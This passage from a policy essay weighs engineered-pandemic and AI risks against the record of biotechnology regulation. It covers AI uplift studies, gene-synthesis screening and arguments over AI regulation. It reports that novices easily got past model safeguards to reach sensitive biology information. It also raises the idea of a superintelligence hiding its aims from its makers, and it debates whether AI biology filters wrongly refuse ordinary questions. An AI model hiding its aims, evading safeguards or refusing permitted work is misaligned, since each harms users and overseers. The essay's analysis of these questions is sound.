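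The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance that an engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe within a century at one in 30. The 2022 tournament that asked specialists and superforecasters about AI also asked them about engineered pathogens. These were the median estimates for the period up to 2100:

| | At least 10% of humanity dies within five years | Extinction |
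|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens: specialists | 3% | 1% |
| Engineered pathogens: superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| AI: specialists | 12% | 3% |
| AI: superforecasters | 2.1% | 0.4% |

The superforecasters thought engineered pathogens were about 80 times less likely to cause extinction than mass death. For AI, they thought extinction was only about five times less likely, presumably because a hostile AI, unlike a virus, could hunt for survivors. All these forecasts came before the warning about mirror life.

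The public evidence behind such estimates is thin, partly because people who know of a specific danger have good reason not to publish it. Nielsen cut a discussion of particular viruses from the published version of his talk, although it was all already public. He acknowledged that critics can dismiss a warning without details as vague, but he still thought it better to leave them out. Readers therefore have to rely more than usual on the judgement of specialists, who in the tournament gave a far higher chance of extinction than the superforecasters did.

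The difference between mass death and extinction matters most to people who care about future generations. A pandemic that killed 400 million people, each with 40 years left to live, would destroy 16 billion years of life. That is a twentieth of the loss if everyone now alive died, but only about a five-thousandth of the loss from extinction if humanity would otherwise have lasted another 10,000 years at its present size.

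Strict rules can be justified even without a risk of extinction. If a line of research carried a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing that pandemic, it would kill 400,000 people a year on average. Gieringer's highest estimate for American deaths from drug delays was 120,000 in a decade. But such a risk can be weighed against benefits in the ordinary way, so an experiment could be worth doing if it was likely enough to prevent a natural pandemic. The survivors of a disaster could also learn from it and change the rules. Yudkowsky's argument that there would be no second try applies much better to mirror life than to enhanced influenza.

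### Does AI help people to do dangerous biology?

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). But answering questions is different from working in a laboratory, where much depends on practised manual skill.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. One could use only the Internet, while the other could also use leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

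Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the Internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant when all participants were counted. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

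This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the Internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The upper limit of 2.62 is more informative, since it makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't need to obtain materials, so the trial left out obstacles that a real attacker would face. The models were also from mid-2025 and are now far out of date.

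AI helped much more in a study without any laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the Internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

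The sample was small, 47 of the 57 people typically completed only one task each, and everyone knew whether they had AI. Still, the effect is too large to dismiss. Together, the two studies suggest that in mid-2025 AI could supply much of the knowledge a novice lacked but little of the manual skill.

Neither study tested whether AI helps trained biologists do something dangerous. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training may benefit more than novices because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. They also have some of the manual skill already. This makes them more worrying than novices. Amodei's examples of virus research with Claude show that some scientists already use AI for sensitive work.

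Newer models have been tested less thoroughly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial that compared how much Reflection's model and a rival model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The participants only wrote plans, and Reflection acknowledges that the study is not statistically significant. Repeating Hong's trial with current models would be far more useful.

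Even if AI helped people greatly with laboratory work, the danger would not rise by the same amount, because an attacker also needs materials, secrecy and a wish to kill. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected the chance of a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as high if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI.

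### How does biology compare with AI?

| | Dangerous biology | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Aims of its own | None | Possibly, and it might hide them |
| Ease of detection | Low, because a small laboratory may be enough | Higher, as long as training needs large data centres |
| Capable actors | Many for known viruses, none yet for mirror life | A few companies |
| Defence | Vaccines, clean air and quarantine work, but often slowly | Unproven, and the system might work around it |

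Pathogens evolve but don't plan, so Yudkowsky's fear that a system will deceive its makers has no counterpart in biology. A pathogen can't pretend to be harmless during a test or persuade a guard to open the door, so precautions that work against one outbreak will usually work against a similar one. Someone also has to create or release an engineered pathogen, by accident or on purpose.

Biology is harder to control than AI in other ways. An AI company needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and only a few firms make the most advanced chips. Biologists use ordinary equipment that hospitals and universities also need. Kalra and colleagues expect few reliable warning signs before someone creates mirror life, and they think secrecy would not work because the materials and skills are spread around the world. This difference may disappear if AI training becomes cheaper,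 which is why MIRI's draft treaty would also restrict research on cheaper methods.

Nielsen thinks the number of people who could do enormous damage has grown. In 1960, only a great power using a sizeable share of the world's resources could threaten humanity. By 2026, bioengineering had plausibly made world-changing destruction possible for much smaller groups. Treaties among governments can restrain great powers but do less to stop a small group that ignores the law.

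Biology has better prospects for defence. Nielsen compares it to fire. Americans spend more than $300 billion a year controlling fire through building materials, alarms and inspections, rather than trying to make matches safe. Cleaner indoor air could likewise protect people from many airborne germs, including ones nobody has identified. But he warns that research can produce new threats faster than institutions adopt such defences. These defences would also do little to protect crops and wild animals if mirror bacteria spread outdoors.

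The two dangers also overlap. Nielsen's main worry about superintelligence is that it would discover cheap ways to cause a catastrophe, and an AI that obeyed its owner could find them for a doomsday cult. Someone who thinks Yudkowsky is wrong about hostile AI could still want to restrict powerful AI because of what people might do with it in biology. This would be an argument for controlling who can use certain abilities, and for a worldwide halt only if those controls failed.

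## What happened when biotechnology was given special rules?

Genetic engineering has had special rules almost since biologists invented it. Fifty years later, we can see what drawbacks those rules had, and whether governments could loosen them once the danger turned out to be smaller than people had feared.

### Scientists who stopped their own work

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some colleagues feared that this could create an infectious form of cancer, and Berg agreed to wait. In July 1974 he and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until they understood the risks better. *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (Reynolds,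 2003) reports that scientists generally observed this moratorium, though no law required it.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the moratorium with graded rules. They put off the most dangerous experiments. For the rest, the riskier an experiment seemed, the more tightly the laboratory had to contain it, and many experiments required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the scheme into official guidelines, which a standing committee would interpret and revise.

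None of the feared disasters happened. The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had worried about "Frankenstein-type microbes coming out of the sewers". To test one of the worst fears, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria, which proved far less infectious than the virus. By about 1982, NIH had dropped most of the rules and left the rest to committees at each university. The FDA approved genetically engineered insulin in 1982.

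LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee, thinks the episode set research back by two or three years at most. He gives this estimate in his foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH at the time. Walters helped run the system, so he may be generous to it. Fredrickson complains that the Asilomar rules severely limited experiments, which made it harder to find out how large the risks were. NIH had to carry out the mouse test in a maximum-security laboratory at a former biological weapons base.

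Still, this is a clear exception to the ratchet of ever more rules that The Roots of Progress describes. Why could NIH relax these?

One reason is that the rules were conditions on grants, which the director could change without asking Congress. Congress considered bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. Grant conditions also worked unusually well at the time because federal money paid for most of the research. Another reason is that scientists could easily test the danger. Each routine experiment that made nobody ill was weak evidence of safety, and the mouse study was much stronger evidence.

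It also helped that the people who had raised the alarm were willing to withdraw it. By early 1979 Maxine Singer, one of the organisers of Asilomar, was complaining that the committee had begun to resemble a "ponderous" regulator. Soon afterwards some of the other organisers wanted to make the remaining rules voluntary. Fredrickson refused but loosened them further. Walters thinks NIH could have moved faster if the 1976 guidelines had contained a procedure for revising them, because without one a proposal to change a rule looked like an attempt to break it.

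Asilomar has critics too. An essay republished by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that its real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves. Reynolds considers the rules a success, but he accepts that they left the public with little to discuss, and that opponents of modified food later took advantage of this. The organisers also kept deliberate misuse off the agenda, so the rules were written for people who were trying to be careful. The treaty banning biological weapons came into force a month after the meeting, with no inspections, and the Soviet Union, which had joined it, was already building a secret programme to engineer deadlier germs.

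### How a plant was made, or what it is

A breeder who wants wheat that survives a weedkiller can expose seeds to radiation or chemicals, grow thousands of mutants and look for one that survives, or she can insert a gene. The two plants may behave much the same in the field. Regulators have argued since the 1980s about whether to judge such plants by the process that made them or by the traits of the plant itself.

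The United States officially chose to regulate biotechnology products by their traits rather than by how they were made. In its Coordinated Framework of 1986, the White House decided that biotechnology needed no new law. The FDA would regulate modified food, the Environmental Protection Agency plants that make their own pesticide, and the Department of Agriculture anything that might be a plant pest. In practice, the Department of Agriculture's role depended heavily on how a plant was made. It usually claimed authority over a plant because the developer had used a piece of DNA from a plant virus or bacterium, even if the finished plant was harmless. In 2017 it had American sellers destroy orange petunias that nobody thought were dangerous, after a Finnish botanist noticed that they contained a maize gene.

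The European Union chose to regulate organisms by how they are made. Under directives of 1990 and 2001, nobody may plant or sell a genetically modified organism without prior approval. Plants bred with radiation or chemicals are exempt because people have grown them for a long time. From 1998 to 2004 the EU approved no new modified crops, and today European farmers grow only one commercially, an insect-resistant maize found mostly in Spain. But European livestock eat millions of tonnes of imported modified soya every year. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fall under the full rules, even where the same change could have happened by chance.

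The safety evidence favours the American theory. In 2010 the European Commission summed up 25 years of research it had funded, by more than 500 independent groups, and concluded that modified organisms are not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. In *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), the US National Academies compared disease rates in North America, where people had eaten modified food since the 1990s, with those in Western Europe, where they mostly hadn't. They found no sign of harm to health, but they also found that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a serious problem for farmers. They recommended judging new plants by how novel and hazardous their traits are, regardless of how the plants were produced.

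These studies cover crops that companies chose to sell, usually after some official review, so they can't establish that every possible modified plant would be safe. But they make it hard to defend rules that require years of review for an inserted gene and none for thousands of random mutations.

Containment has been less reassuring. In 2000 a genetically modified maize turned up in taco shells, although American regulators had allowed it only in animal feed because its protein might cause allergies. Companies recalled hundreds of products. Government scientists tested people who had reported reactions and found no evidence that the maize was to blame, but if the protein had been dangerous, the restriction would not have protected the people who ate it.

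### What did the delay cost?

Surveys paid for by CropLife International, an industry group, put the average cost of bringing a new modified trait to market at $136 million in 2011 and $115 million in 2022. Regulatory work accounted for about a quarter of the first figure and more than a third of the second. The average time rose from 13 years to more than 16. The figures are large companies' reports of their own costs and include approvals in many countries. But even half the cost would be too expensive for most universities, which helps to explain why the main modified crops are maize, soya and cotton with traits that suit big seed companies.

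Critics most often cite golden rice, which contains added genes for making beta-carotene, a substance the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. The inventors announced the rice in 2000. The Philippines approved it for planting in 2021, and in 2024 a court there revoked the permit, citing scientific disagreement about the rice's safety.

The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014) that a decade of delay had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India. The calculation wrongly treats the rice as ready in the early 2000s. The first version contained so little beta-carotene that researchers developed another in 2005, with about 20 times as much. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and his colleague Dominic Glover pointed out in 2016 that the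 rice also yielded less than local varieties in Philippine trials. Breeders had to start again with a different line. An earlier study of India estimated that golden rice might remove between about 9% and 59% of the harm from vitamin A deficiency, depending largely on how many people ate it.

Supporters reply that regulation caused some of these technical delays. Because each insertion of a gene needs its own expensive approval, developers had to choose one early, before they knew how well it would perform, and outdoor trials were slow to arrange. (Protesters also destroyed one of the Philippine trial plots in 2013.) This is plausible, but it means nobody can say how much of the 1.4 million is due to the rules.

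The evidence is clearer for an insect-resistant aubergine that India's environment minister blocked in 2010, although the government's own expert committee had cleared it. Bangladesh approved the same technology three years later. Ahmed, Hoddinott and colleagues (2021) found in a randomised trial with Bangladeshi farmers that the modified aubergine raised yields by more than 40% and cut pesticide use by more than a third. Indian farmers went without those gains, and they and their customers were exposed to more insecticide.

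For 35 years the EU has regulated genetically engineered plants according to how they were made, but it is moving toward also considering the genetic changes they contain. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to exempt a gene-edited plant from most of the rules if it has no more than 20 changes of a kind that could also arise naturally or through ordinary breeding. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides would not qualify. Organic growers object that shoppers could not avoid the food because only the seed would be labeled, and small breeders worry about patents. The limit of 20 is somewhat arbitrary, since radiation can cause far more changes.

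### Paying for dangerous viruses

The US government was much slower to restrict experiments that could start a pandemic. It had no policy designed for such experiments when two laboratories altered bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets in 2011. In October 2014, after government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu, the White House paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, and a panel at the health department began to review such projects before NIH paid for them. The panel saw only a handful, because NIH decided which ones to send. NIH did not send the coronavirus research it was helping to fund in Wuhan.

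In 2024 the White House widened the range of studies that needed special review. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) notes that the new rules were still narrower than an earlier proposal. Marc Lipsitch, the epidemiologist who had estimated the risk of such work ten years before, gave the new rules an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the rules were clearer than the old guidance, but he regretted that the public would learn little about the risky projects.

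On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order to replace it within 120 days. According to a notice from the University of Maine, NIH began to end its support for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" and countries with weak oversight, and to suspend its support for such research elsewhere. But the deadline passed without a replacement. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that he was very disappointed, and the magazine saw signs that NIH was still funding risky virology.

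The replacement, dated 20 July 2026, came more than ten months late. The U.S. government now refuses to fund research that is likely to produce any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen deadlier or more transmissible, helping it evade vaccines, changing which species it infects, and recreating one that has died out. Scientists must classify their own proposals. If a project might produce one of the outcomes, an independent board reviews it, normally within 90 days. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists judged not to be dangerous. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-sciences funding for five years.

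Scientists disagree about whether this is the right target. Simon Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy's coverage of both the bird flu experiments and the revival of the 1918 influenza. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the categories are so broad that the country will be less able to respond to outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the society's strategy chief says the government should invest in safer laboratories and training instead. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch, who wanted stricter controls, as saying that officials could apply the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive".

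The text supports him. Its definition of serious harm to society includes a surge in hospital admissions or trade losses for an important farm product, so the ban could cover germs that would never cause a pandemic. A researcher who faces a five-year penalty will probably avoid even permitted work that is close to what is banned. But the ban doesn't cover purely computational work, such as designing a new virus, unless foreign "entities of concern" take part. It also doesn't cover research that a company funds itself. In a footnote, the U.S. government acknowledges that stopping private research would require a new law.

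Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance to universities, and they have until mid-January 2027 to update their own rules. The 2025 suspension continues until an agency has published its guidance and the review system exists.

### DNA by mail order

In 2002 American scientists built a working poliovirus from DNA they had ordered from a supplier. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and the government. Companies wrote screening software in the mid-2000s, and in 2010 the health department issued voluntary guidance.

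In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, explains how suppliers screen orders. They compare an order with a database of known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, they investigate the customer and the purpose before deciding whether to make the DNA. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a supplier that doesn't screen can win business from those that do. Gammack also worries that AI can redesign a dangerous sequence until it no longer resembles anything in the database, or help someone split it into pieces that look harmless.

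People can already get past the present screening system without AI. In an FBI-approved test, Rey Edison, Kevin Esvelt and a colleague at MIT used simple disguises to order fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them.

The Biden administration's 2024 framework made screening DNA orders a condition of federal research money, but suppliers only attested that they complied. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced it with a stricter policy. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes the new rules. From October 2027, anyone with federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers, who must screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters and check who is buying. Government testers will try to fool the suppliers. The policy also covers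 benchtop DNA printers, which must refuse any job that an approved screening system hasn't cleared.

Customers who take no federal money can still buy from suppliers that don't screen, so Gammack and other suppliers are asking for a law requiring screening. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in an open letter supporting one, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Even the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, has published a case for such a law. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that Congress would only be putting into law what responsible companies already do. Bills are before both houses of Congress.

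The companies' argument for regulation is sound, because an attacker needs only one careless supplier. It is still reasonable to suspect companies that ask for regulation of wanting to burden their competitors, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists capture by the industry among the risks. Hopkins also thinks an American law could raise standards abroad, since foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep their American customers.

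| Rule | Who must follow it |
|---|---|
| EU approval of modified crops | Anyone who wants to grow or sell them |
| US controls on listed pathogens, such as Ebola and the 1918 influenza | Anyone who holds them |
| US ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research | Recipients of federal research money |
| US screening policy of November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science money |
| UK screening guidance of 2024 | Nobody, because it is voluntary |
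| EU screening duties, which the Commission proposed in December 2025 | Suppliers, if the proposal becomes law |

American law doesn't generally require a private laboratory to get permission before making an unlisted virus more contagious, although it can require a garden centre to destroy harmless petunias.

### A biologist's complaint

AI companies have also added restrictions of their own. In June 2026 an anonymous biologist attacked Anthropic's restrictions in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post published by Cremieux. The biologist wrote that the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model at its release stopped people from asking about their own health problems or undergraduate coursework, and that a history of interest in biology might be enough to make the model refuse every question. The biologist worries more that governments will make such filters compulsory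 and go on to restrict biotechnology itself.

The biologist argues that whoever wants the restriction must justify it, and that Anthropic hasn't. Since all technology can be misused, Anthropic would have to show that AI in biology does unusually more harm than good. The biologist also points out a bias in the use of cars, aircraft and drugs by Anthropic's Dario Amodei as examples to support regulation. People remember those rules because they lasted, but few recall that the United States once classed encryption software as a munition. And the biologist doubts that intelligence alone can speed up biology much, because experiments on living things take time.

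One of the post's own examples is badly chosen. It cites India as a country with loose drug rules and few deaths from misused medicine, but in 2022 the World Health Organization linked cough syrups made in India to the deaths of at least 66 children in the Gambia. (Mechanize, the AI company whose founders dispute Yudkowsky's argument, sponsored the post.)

The complaint that such filters obstruct ordinary research is stronger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people ask a model a million biology questions a day and that ten come from someone planning harm. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will stop nine or ten dangerous questions and about 10,000 harmless ones. That could still be worthwhile if one of the ten would have led to a pandemic, but it will annoy the students and researchers who lose an answer and never see the benefit.

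Anthropic has a partial answer. When it first put strict biology filters on a model, in 2025, it said it could exempt vetted users with a legitimate need. The study by Zhang and colleagues also supports its fear that AI gives novices real help. But most of the novices in the study easily got past the safeguards of the time, so the filters seem to have inconvenienced honest users without hindering anyone else much.

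Checking DNA orders is a better way to intervene than blocking questions to AI models. Screening covers only what someone is trying to make, so it doesn't affect a student who asks about viruses. If every supplier had to screen properly, AI companies would have less reason to block such questions.

### Good exceptions and bad targets

Defenders and opponents of exceptional rules can both use this history. Europe restricted genetically modified plants for decades, though they turned out to be about as safe as any others. The world's largest funder of medical research paid for experiments on pandemic viruses with little special oversight. Someone who distrusts governments could reasonably conclude that governments will restrict whatever frightens voters. Modified food was new and on supermarket shelves, but hardly anyone had heard of the virus experiments on ferrets before 2011.

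But the failures have in common that they defined the exception by a method. The EU's rules therefore covered harmless plants along with any dangerous ones. The Asilomar scientists instead graded experiments by how much harm they might do, and their exception was short and placed little burden on research. This contrast supports Yudkowsky's instinct to encourage biochemistry in general but make an exception for deadly viruses. It also suggests a risk in defining an exception for AI by the technique or the amount of computing involved, as MIRI's draft treaty does, because such a definition can keep covering harmless systems long after people know they are harmless.

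A severe pandemic could do far more harm than the delay of golden rice. On the highest reading of the golden rice estimate, India lost 1.4 million years of life to regulation alone. The pandemic in the earlier example, which killed 400 million people, took 16 billion years of life. A rule that lowered the chance of such a pandemic by one in 11,000 would therefore save, on average, as many years of life as the golden rice delay took. This makes clumsy rules easier to justify for dangerous pathogens than for crops, provided that the rules lower the risk. A funding ban that moves the work to a private laboratory may not lower it.

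Rules that bind everybody can be harder to relax. NIH could relax its rules on recombinant DNA quickly because they were only conditions on grants, but for the same reason its rules on pathogens don't cover privately funded research today. The EU's crop rules bind everybody, and the EU has taken 35 years to agree on loosening them. Congress could reduce the problem by putting an expiry date or a compulsory review into a binding law, which is what Walters thinks the 1976 guidelines lacked.

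But a review needs evidence. Biologists learned that recombinant DNA was safe by testing it on mice in a sealed laboratory, where a bad result would have harmed only the mice. Nobody has yet designed a comparably safe test for mirror bacteria, or for a superintelligence that might hide its aims. A ban on either might be correct, but it might also be very hard to end if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

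## If governments regulate badly, why trust them with AI?

The economist Robin Hanson distrusts regulators about as much as Yudkowsky does, and the two have argued about AI since 2008. In September 2026 he explained why he thinks a government-imposed pause on AI is risky. He accepts that the usual remedies, lawsuits and threats of retaliation, might fail against AIs that were powerful and coordinated enough to take over the world, but he objects to how governments would have to change to stop such AIs.

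Only a few American and Chinese companies can build the most powerful systems today, so many supporters of a pause think a treaty between the two countries would be enough. But Hanson estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, with a range of threefold to thirtyfold. At the tenfold rate, answers that once cost $1 million would now cost $100. As prices fall, more countries, firms and other groups can afford to make, buy or rent powerful AI. To keep control of AI at a given level of power, officials would have to supervise more of these groups every year. Eventually they would have to monitor ordinary computers as well as specialised chips.

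The border between AI and other software is also unclear. A law could specify the structure that today's leading systems share, but people could build powerful systems in many other ways. Agencies also tend to expand their authority, even when technology and public opinion don't change. Hanson therefore thinks an AI regulator could end up in charge of most software and hardware.

Some people would regulate only the most powerful AI systems at any given time, exempting systems once more powerful ones surpass them. Hanson replies that if the rules hold back the leaders, others will catch up, and the number of regulated systems will grow anyway. Enforcing such rules in many countries would take something like a world government, but existing global regulators can do little more than criticize.

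He also doubts that the pause would be short, because nobody seems close to knowing how to control a superintelligence, and people mostly learn to control things by handling examples of them. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* allows for a halt of decades and suggests lifting it after researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI pursue the aims people intend. Researchers could go on studying existing systems, but it is hard to see how they could build that record on systems nobody is allowed to build. One of Hanson's readers had a better answer, that much of the danger comes from companies making careless mistakes in a hurry, and that extra time would let them use the safety ideas they already have.

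Hanson grants that a bad enough problem can justify an unreliable and damaging remedy. So even his objection depends partly on how likely an AI takeover is.

### What would officials do with the power?

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, would wait before regulating AI. Sooran, in *Cochrane's Law*, sums up Cochrane's 2024 essay on AI as a rule that governments should leave a new technology alone until they have enough experience to understand its effects. Cochrane asks whether a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rule book for the Boeing 737 without killing air travel. In his conclusion, reprinted in Reason's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, he complains that people say "we" must manage new technology without explaining who "we" are.

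He is most persuasive about prior approval of chatbots. In the Cato Institute's 2026 podcast *AI Must We Act Now*, he says that chatbots are "catnip for censorship" because they spread human knowledge. He predicts that officials testing a new model would start by asking it who really won the 2020 election. But inspectors who only count the operations in a training run have much less chance to censor, because they never need to read the model's answers.

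Cochrane was mostly discussing jobs and free speech. His rule fits catastrophes badly, as an example from his own essay shows. He thinks covid almost certainly came from an engineered virus, a far stronger claim than the evidence supports, and he concludes that gain-of-function research was what needed regulating. Under his rule, governments could not have regulated that research until after the pandemic.

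Tabarrok (2024) argues in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that politicians have little incentive to prevent a global catastrophe, because most of the harm would fall outside any one country's borders and after the next election. He expects governments to neglect the risk, as they neglect public debt and climate change. When OpenAI's Sam Altman testified to the US Senate in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's warning that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs. Other senators asked about royalties for local newspapers and for the country singer Garth Brooks.

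Even a successful campaign can backfire. Environmentalists won the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires reviews of projects that need federal approval. Tabarrok writes that oil and gas projects later got exemptions that solar and wind farms didn't, so the law now obstructs the replacement of fossil fuels. One reader replied that Tabarrok would have to show why this law is a better guide to regulating AI than the Clean Air Act or the bans on CFCs and leaded petrol. That is fair, because a single example can't show how often laws backfire.

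In *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, the pseudonymous 1a3orn (2023) illustrates similar failures with short stories. In one, a safety researcher wants to investigate a model's possibly dangerous abilities, but her manager makes her fix its trouble recognising people with facial tattoos instead, because the regulator won't approve the model otherwise. In another, officials refuse computing time to a small group that studies how models work, while approving huge training runs for defence contractors they already know. 1a3orn doesn't expect every story to come true, but strongly expects more than one of these patterns to occur if heavy regulation passes.

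### When delay is the aim

In a debate under Tabarrok's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo replied that Yudkowsky and other supporters of a ban are well aware of how regulation misfires, but want to try it because they expect the world to do even worse without it. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) similarly argues that governments should certainly try to regulate AI, though they will probably fail.

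A more hopeful version of this reply starts from Yudkowsky's view that regulators usually err by blocking things. American officials kept a useful heart drug from patients for months and helped make reactors too expensive to build. These were failures because people needed the drug and the electricity, but the same habit of delay would be useful against a product that would kill everyone. A reader responding to *An upcoming US Supreme Court case may impede AI governance* (NickGabs, 2023) suggested that agencies may consistently overregulate, but that for AI "overregulation is preferable to underregulation", while in most other fields the opposite is true.

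Officials also need less skill to forbid a technology than to guide its development. They would have to know how to make a superintelligence safe before they could certify one, and MIRI points out that regulators don't know this any more than companies do. Enforcing a limit on training mainly requires finding chips and checking what people use them for. One reader of Cochrane's essay agreed with him that governments would regulate AI badly, and preferred an international pause for that reason.

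A clear prohibition would also leave less to interpretation. NickGabs worried that the Supreme Court would stop judges from deferring to agencies' readings of vague laws, and that an expert AI regulator would then have too little freedom. The court ended that deference in 2024, but this would matter less for a ban whose limits Congress had written into the law.

The last part of the reply is that nobody can reverse an extinction, whereas governments can repeal a needless ban, although many people may have died waiting for the medicine superintelligence would have brought.

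But regulation might cause irreversible disasters too. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, told Kokotajlo that the rules Yudkowsky's side wants could lead to totalitarianism, or could put AI in the hands of governments that are worse than companies at making it safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strict rules halve the risk from AI but add a 5% risk of such a disaster. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 80% should welcome the rules, because the total risk falls to about 45%. If they put it at 10%, the total stays about the same, and at 5% it rises to about 7.5%. Ngo concluded that people with moderate fears about AI and people with extreme fears might no longer be natural allies.

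### Too much regulation, or the wrong kind?

The reply assumes that governments err towards strictness. Another reader of NickGabs disagreed: "Governments don’t consistently over-regulate. They consistently regulate poorly." This reader gave the example of a city that cracks down on skateboarding but not on shoplifting, and predicted that governments would make many rules about AI bias and do almost nothing to prevent extinction. Someone else objected that the police do arrest persistent shoplifters. A better example from the same discussion is the Federal Aviation Administration, which required the rocket company SpaceX to prepare a report on local events of the Mexican War and to replace missing ornaments on a historical marker.

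This reply fits the record better than the claim it answers. Governments were strict with harmless petunias and lax with bird flu experiments, and they made nuclear power expensive while allowing coal smoke to kill far more people than nuclear power did. If that is the pattern, slowing things down is not a good enough reason to support AI regulation, because the regulation might slow medical uses of AI without slowing the race to superintelligence.

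The objection that governments regulate badly is weaker against one specific ban. Kokotajlo said he would not use a megaphone to call for "more regulation of AI", but wanted particular rules that he thought would work, such as requiring companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do. Another of Tabarrok's critics argued that bad rules will have plenty of supporters anyway, so if people who worry about extinction stay away, the law will be just as long and will leave out their concerns. Tabarrok replied that their warnings also give politicians an excuse for unrelated measures, as Altman's testimony did.

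Officials have sometimes paid attention to the right danger. In 2024 the Biden administration gave Paul Christiano, who is very worried about an AI takeover, a senior post at its new AI safety institute. The institute could test models but had no power to stop a company from releasing one, so the appointment doesn't show that officials were willing to restrict AI.

Rules can also make companies less honest about what they are building. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* predicts that developers will present powerful new models as small updates to old ones to avoid costly certification. Boeing similarly presented the 737 MAX as a version of an existing aircraft, and two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. MIRI's draft partly guards against this by setting a lower limit for further training of an existing model than for training a new one.

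### Large firms, foreign rivals and armies

Cochrane thinks AI companies ask for regulation because they want to stop competitors from building on their ideas. A company that has spent $100 billion on a model may have only about six months before it is out of date. In one of 1a3orn's stories, Congress requires a licence for large models, which wipes out the free ones that anyone can download, and the biggest companies' profits double.

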